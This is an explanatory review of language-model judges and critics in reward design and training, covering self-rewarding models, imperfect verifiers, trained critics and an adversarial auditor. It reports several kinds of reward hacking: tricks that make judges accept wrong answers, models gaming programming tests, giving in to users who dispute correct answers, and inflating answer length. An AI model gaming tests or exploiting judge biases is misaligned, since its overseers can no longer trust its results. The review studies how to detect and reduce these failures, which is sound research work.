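In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model on its own scores for its answers, starting from Meta's Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new request and scored them out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the improved model repeated the process. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its judgments agreed with human rankings somewhat more often.

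That is evidence against the idea that self-reward must go wrong quickly. But GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the average answer more than doubled in length between the first and third versions. Language models often favour longer answers when they judge, so some of the measured gain may reflect a bias towards length that GPT-4 and the self-rewarding model share.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a more guarded version of self-grading to train Kimi K2. For open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers in pairs against written criteria, and the results served as its reward. Training also kept updating the model's judging with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Outside measurement therefore still influenced how the model judged, although it couldn't check the open-ended answers.

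Moonshot's technical report acknowledges that the criteria can favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous. A more careful judge would not have fixed this flaw, because it would have applied the same criteria. We also can't tell from Kimi K2's strong overall results how much the self-critique reward contributed, since it was only one part of the training.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that models which reason better are usually better judges too, especially in mathematics and programming. This gives researchers good reason to hope that a model will judge its own work better as it improves. However, in experiments by Lu and colleagues on the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even though they became better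 at solving problems and at checking other families' answers.

An older copy of the model can also serve as the judge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an earlier checkpoint (a saved version from before the latest training) labels the preferences used to train the current model. This keeps the judge from changing at the same time as the model, but the two share most of their training.

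In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to answer medical questions. Qwen3 8B's score on the hard questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08 after training with itself as the judge. With Qwen3 8B as their judge, the 4B model also fell, from 0.15 to 0.09, and the 1.7B model fell from 0.08 to 0.06. The decline was therefore not specific to self-judgment, and the researchers have not found its cause.

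### How good does the judge have to be?

The main finding of Plesner and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the best evidence against these worries. They compared 12 language models as judges during training on medical, legal and financial questions. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the results. With the small open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as judge, the trained model came within about 1 percentage point of the best result on average, and grading cost nearly 99% less than with the stronger models.

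A judge's agreement with the stronger models also didn't reliably predict how well training went. On the mixed set of medical questions, GPT OSS 20B agreed with the stronger models more than Gemma 4 26B did, but training with it as the judge led to a score of 0.37, compared with 0.45 when Gemma was the judge. Very poor judges still harmed training. Under the weakest judge, the smallest model ended up writing answers about one token long.

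Simple arithmetic helps to explain this tolerance. Suppose a judge should give a good answer 1 and a bad answer 0, but reverses its verdict at random with probability e. Good answers then average 1 − e and bad ones e, so the difference is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If 20% of verdicts are wrong at random, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6. This weakens the training signal, but good answers still earn more. Plesner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three of them added similar random errors to unit-test results for code. With up to 20% of the results wrong, performance stayed within about 1 point of training without errors.

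Errors that favour a particular behaviour don't average out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 83.8% of correct mathematics answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives correct answers a clear advantage on average. But the review also describes tricks, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, that led Llama 3 70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average. The worst case across judges was 95%. Training would favour a trick that passes 95% of the time over a correct answer that passes 84% of the time.

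Flaws in reward code are usually systematic. A program that misreads an action number does so at every step of every attempt, so more training can't average out the mistake. The false reward-hacking warnings on the simulated robots were just as consistent.

Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking. In the legal and financial tasks, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and the experiment doesn't show whether the extra text was useful. The three scoring models could also share the training judges' biases. In a small check, two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts on medical answers and found no errors.

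The most important difference from reward design is that people wrote the criteria for the medical tasks, and the judge only had to decide whether an answer met them. The study therefore supports using a cheap, imperfect judge to apply a sound objective, but it doesn't test what happens when the model also writes the objective. Even a judge that made no mistakes would approve the thrown package if the criterion covered only delivery.

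## Which outside checks make the critic more reliable?

An outside check is useful when it supplies information that both the designer and the critic lack. A person watching the agent can see it throw a package it was meant to push, and a test run can show that the critic's advice made a program worse. The checks differ in which errors they expose and how many resources they require.

### Errors that a person can see

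A person can notice that a request was incomplete even when the agent has followed it literally. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write a reward, trained an agent on it, and showed a person a video of the agent and its learning curve, but not the code. GPT-4 then rewrote the reward using the person's comment. In one task, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to lie down, and the instruction didn't specify which way up. The person commented on the position of its torso, and the next agent lay down the way the person wanted.

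Comments also helped when the agent couldn't do the task at all. Two rounds of comments raised a robot arm's success rate at stacking one cube on another from zero to nearly 100%. In that case, GPT-4's first prompt included an expert's reward for a different task as an example. Without the example, the first rewards were worse and the comments helped less. Each result comes from only three reward functions. The researchers also wrote the comments themselves, so an ordinary user's comments might help less.

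A search also needs a way to choose between rewards, and *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses people's preferences. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions and an agent trains on each. Evaluators watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, pick the better agent or call a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs work.

The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, turns these choices into scores. Every agent starts at 1,500. When agent A meets agent B, A's expected result is

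E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where a win is 1, a tie is 0.5 and a loss is 0. Beating an equal adds 16 points, and beating an agent rated 200 points higher adds about 24. A new reward function stays in the search only if its agent's rating is at least the average of its group. GPT-4 makes the next generation by changing one component of an existing function or combining components from two. Its prompt includes the comments that the evaluators ticked.

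REvolve Auto, the automatic version, selects with a hand-written success metric and gives GPT-4 training statistics instead of comments. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka both ways. A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best agents from each method:

| Task | REvolve | REvolve Auto | Eureka with human feedback | Eureka | Expert-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 | 1397 |
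| Running as a humanoid | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 | 1407 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 | 1415 |

REvolve has a moderate Elo lead over its automatic version. Its agent should win about 57% of comparisons between the two in driving and 60% in the other two tasks, counting a tie as half a win. In driving, an expert human driver scored 1586, only 11 points above REvolve.

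The comparison changes both how rewards are selected and what feedback GPT-4 reads, so it doesn't show which change helped. REvolve's agents also scored higher on the hand-written metric, even though only the automatic version used that metric for selection, so the evaluators' comments may have mattered more than their choices between clips. The driving metric covers collisions, speed and distance from the route but leaves out smoothness, which the task description includes and a person can see.

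A full search took 1,400 human choices, from ten evaluators who each judged 20 pairs per generation. Training took 24 to 50 hours per generation on 16 graphics cards, or one to two weeks in total, and evaluators had to be available throughout. Because each search required so much computation and human time, Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds.

### Errors in the critic's advice

Where a computer can check the final result, a critic can learn from the consequences of its own advice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems with a method called CTRL. (This is a different Xie from the one behind Text2Reward.)

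A fixed model writes a program. The critic reads it and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the fixed model revises the program. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. To separate good advice from easy problems, CTRL samples several critiques of the same program and scores each one relative to the group:

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

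If only one of four critiques leads to a working program, that critique scores 1.73 and the other three score −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, each scores zero and the critic learns nothing from that problem.

Both the program writer and the critic started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. These are the results of one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems:

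| Feedback before the revision | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Trained critic | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Training the critic helped as much as showing the test results to an untrained one. A reward critic usually sees results after a training run, so a trained critic might be most useful for reviewing code before that run. The gap between the trained and untrained critics also widened with more revisions. After five rounds, the writer solved 16.2% of problems with the trained critic and 9.2% with the untrained one.

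*Critique-RL* found that in mathematics, critics rewarded only for the revised answer became either too cautious, leaving wrong answers alone, or too eager, leading the writer to change right ones. Their verdicts improved for right answers or for wrong answers, but not for both. Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for a correct verdict on the original answer. In the second, it receives 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict.

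On the MATH test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7% of problems without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The accuracy of the critic's verdicts rose from 71.4% under CTRL's method to 85.2%. The average gain over no critic was 9.0 percentage points on three tests that matched the training material and 5.7 on two that did not. Verdict accuracy would matter especially for a reward critic that could cancel training runs.

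Even a trained critic will be wrong about some problems. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a coder and a critic together and limit the critic's influence to cases where its scores match the test results. The coder writes eight programs for a problem, the computer tests them all, and the critic predicts each program's chance of passing. The training signal for each program is

A + 0.5 × ρ × S

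A is the program's test result relative to the group, and S is the critic's score relative to the group. The rank correlation between the results and the scores, ρ, runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose two of four programs pass, and the critic gives the passing ones 0.9 and 0.6 and the failing ones 0.5 and 0.2. Then ρ is 0.89, and the signals change from 1, 1, −1 and −1 to 1.63, 1.09, −1.09 and −1.63. The coder learns most from the programs the critic judged most confidently. If the critic had given the passing programs 0.9 and 0.2 and the failing ones 0.6 and 0.5, ρ would be zero and the critic's scores would have no effect.

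With Qwen3-8B, ExecuCritic solved an average of 48.3% of problems across six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for ordinary training without a critic. When Cao and He made the coder always trust the critic (ρ = 1), the average fell to 46.0%. On repairs to real software projects, letting the critic choose which programs to run first cut the test runs per solved task from 18.6 to 10.7. A critic that they prompted but did not train tended to predict that plausible but wrong programs would pass. Its predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the trained critic.

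CTRL and ExecuCritic used programming problems and Critique-RL used mainly mathematics, so none of this evidence comes from reward design. Testing time is the main obstacle to trying these methods there. CTRL's training set had 18,820 problems, and testing a program usually takes seconds. Testing a reward function requires a training run, which lasted at least half an hour in Text2Reward's experiments. At that rate, testing one revision per problem would take a single machine over a year. Old logs could save some of that time, because Critique-RL's first stage needs only a finished attempt and its result, and a single Eureka search produces up to 400 of those.

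### Exploits that nobody has noticed

Tests and human reviewers judge whatever behaviour the agent produces. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to look for behaviour that a reward wrongly favours and another to detect it. Their reward is a neural network trained on people's choices between language model answers, and it stays fixed throughout.

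One model, the Hacker, writes answers. A second model, the Auditor, is a small classifier that uses the reward network's internal activations to estimate the probability, p, that an answer deserves its score. The Hacker gets more reward when the reward network scores its answer highly and the Auditor accepts the answer as genuine.

The Auditor learns what genuine answers look like from answers that people preferred and that also did well on a separate measure of the task. It learns what exploits look like from the Hacker's suspicious answers. An answer is suspicious if it scores well above the one people preferred but its activations don't lie in the direction that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

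After this contest, Beigi and colleagues train a new model with the reward multiplied by p^γ, where p is the Auditor's score for the answer and a higher γ penalizes suspected exploits more. On a test set, p averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with p = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with p = 0.21 keeps 4%.

They tested the method on three known kinds of reward hacking. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

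| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward network retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests in programming tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the hacking without making the model much less useful. Helpfulness fell only from 79.2 to 78.6, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward network on what the Hacker found also helped, but less.

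The Auditor still misclassified 4% to 9% of answers, and it had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of exploit. When it was trained on exploits involving either disputed answers or length and tested on the other kind, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit about 76% of the time. This fell to between 55% and 62% when either the training or the test involved programming, compared with 50% for guessing.

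Of the method's two halves, only the search for exploits applies to reward code, which has no internal activations for an Auditor to read. Any agent trained on reward code already looks for high reward by whatever route it can find. In the key-and-door task, someone could wall off the goal and train an agent on the same reward. An agent that can't reach the goal should earn 0.45 for the key and door and a little for moving, so one that earns 6.40 has found an exploit. This check would require a training run and would miss exploits that the agent didn't happen to learn. Beigi and colleagues tested only learned reward networks, so the method's value for reward code is unknown.

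### Errors that the designer and critic share

A critic from another model family may not share the designer's misconceptions. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from checking answers by a different family, although leading models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Those results concern spotting errors. CTRL's experiments include a small, direct test of whether a different critic leads to better revisions, because they use Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. The table gives the average share of problems solved after one revision, over three programming tests and without any special training for the critic:

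| Writer | No critic | Qwen2.5-Coder as critic | GPT-4o as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 38.75% | 39.45% | 40.15% |
| GPT-4o | 43.53% | 44.09% | 44.40% |

GPT-4o was the better critic for both writers, including itself, so its general ability may matter more than whether it comes from a different family than the writer. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let a be GPT-4o's advantage as a critic and b the benefit of using a critic from a different family, and assume that both are the same for either writer. The first row gives a + b = 0.70 and the second gives b − a = −0.31, so b is about 0.2 percentage points. On the individual tests, b is 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, so the data show no consistent benefit from a different family.

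Training the critic had a larger effect, though not always a good one. The critic that CTRL trained from Qwen2.5-Coder raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own criticism raised it to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained version. It would be sensible to choose a critic by measuring how much it helps a particular designer, rather than assuming that another company's model will help. These are programming results, but a critic of reward code also has to predict what an agent will learn.

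### Checking the key-and-door reward

The flawed key-and-door reward adds 0.02 for every forward action, so an agent can get more reward by pressing against a wall than by finishing the task. Unit tests and a ranking of saved trajectories could catch this flaw before training, while the other checks need a trained agent.

A unit test runs the reward code on a short, known sequence of events. The simplest version only checks that the code runs. Xie and colleagues did this in Text2Reward and sent any error messages back to GPT-4, which cut the share of faulty functions from 10% to near zero. (Text2Reward's code failed far more often in Sun and colleagues' tests, so that success may depend on the set-up.) A more useful test compares two behaviours:

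```python
def total(steps):
    memory = set()
    return sum(reward_fn(action, task_reward, event, memory)
               for action, task_reward, event in steps)

wall = [(FORWARD, 0, None)] * 640
assert total(wall) < total(direct_route)
```

`direct_route` lists the 18 steps that finish the task. The test fails because pressing against the wall earns 12.80 and the direct route earns only 1.66. With the bonus reduced to 0.002, the totals are 1.28 and 1.45, and the test passes. The test runs in a fraction of a second, but it covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. If the designer also writes the tests, a misreading of action 0 could appear in both the test and the reward.

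Ranking saved trajectories, as CARD does, can expose a shortcut that nobody predicted if an earlier agent took it. CARD's average reward per step would miss this flaw, but comparing total rewards would reveal it, even with recordings of an agent acting at random. MiniGrid has seven actions, so a random agent presses forward about 91 times in 640 steps and earns about 1.83, more than it would by taking the direct route. However, totals can make a sound reward look bad because failed attempts last longer.

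A held-out success metric, computed after training, tests whether the search has fitted its own target too closely. If the designer's feedback and the selection step both use the share of attempts that reach the goal, someone else could keep back a second metric, such as the share that reach it within 40 steps, and compute it once for the final agent. An agent that wanders and reaches the goal only at step 640 would pass the first metric and fail the second. This check requires only some extra test attempts, but it works only if the result is kept from the designer. If the designer revises the reward in response, or the search uses the second metric to choose a winner, that metric becomes another target. The check also misses anything that neither metric measures, such as gentleness in the package task.

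Training agents with several random seeds shows whether a good result was luck. If a reward produces a successful agent with 60% of seeds, a single run has a 60% chance of making it look reliable, but five runs would all succeed only 8% of the time. Five runs take five times as much compute, and they may reveal little on a task such as DoorKey, where Wang and colleagues found that the seed made almost no difference. More seeds can't reveal a misunderstood objective, because all five agents would learn the same wrong behaviour.

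A person reviewing recordings would notice within seconds that an agent was walking in circles, and might also object to one that wandered for 600 steps before finishing. The Reward Design Agent gives a similar job to a model that looks at images, but visual judges tend to mistake failures for successes. People can easily miss rare failures. If an agent fails in 5% of its attempts, someone who watches 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. The reviewer may also see the problem without knowing its cause. A designer who receives the comment "it keeps walking in circles" still has to trace the circling to the forward bonus.
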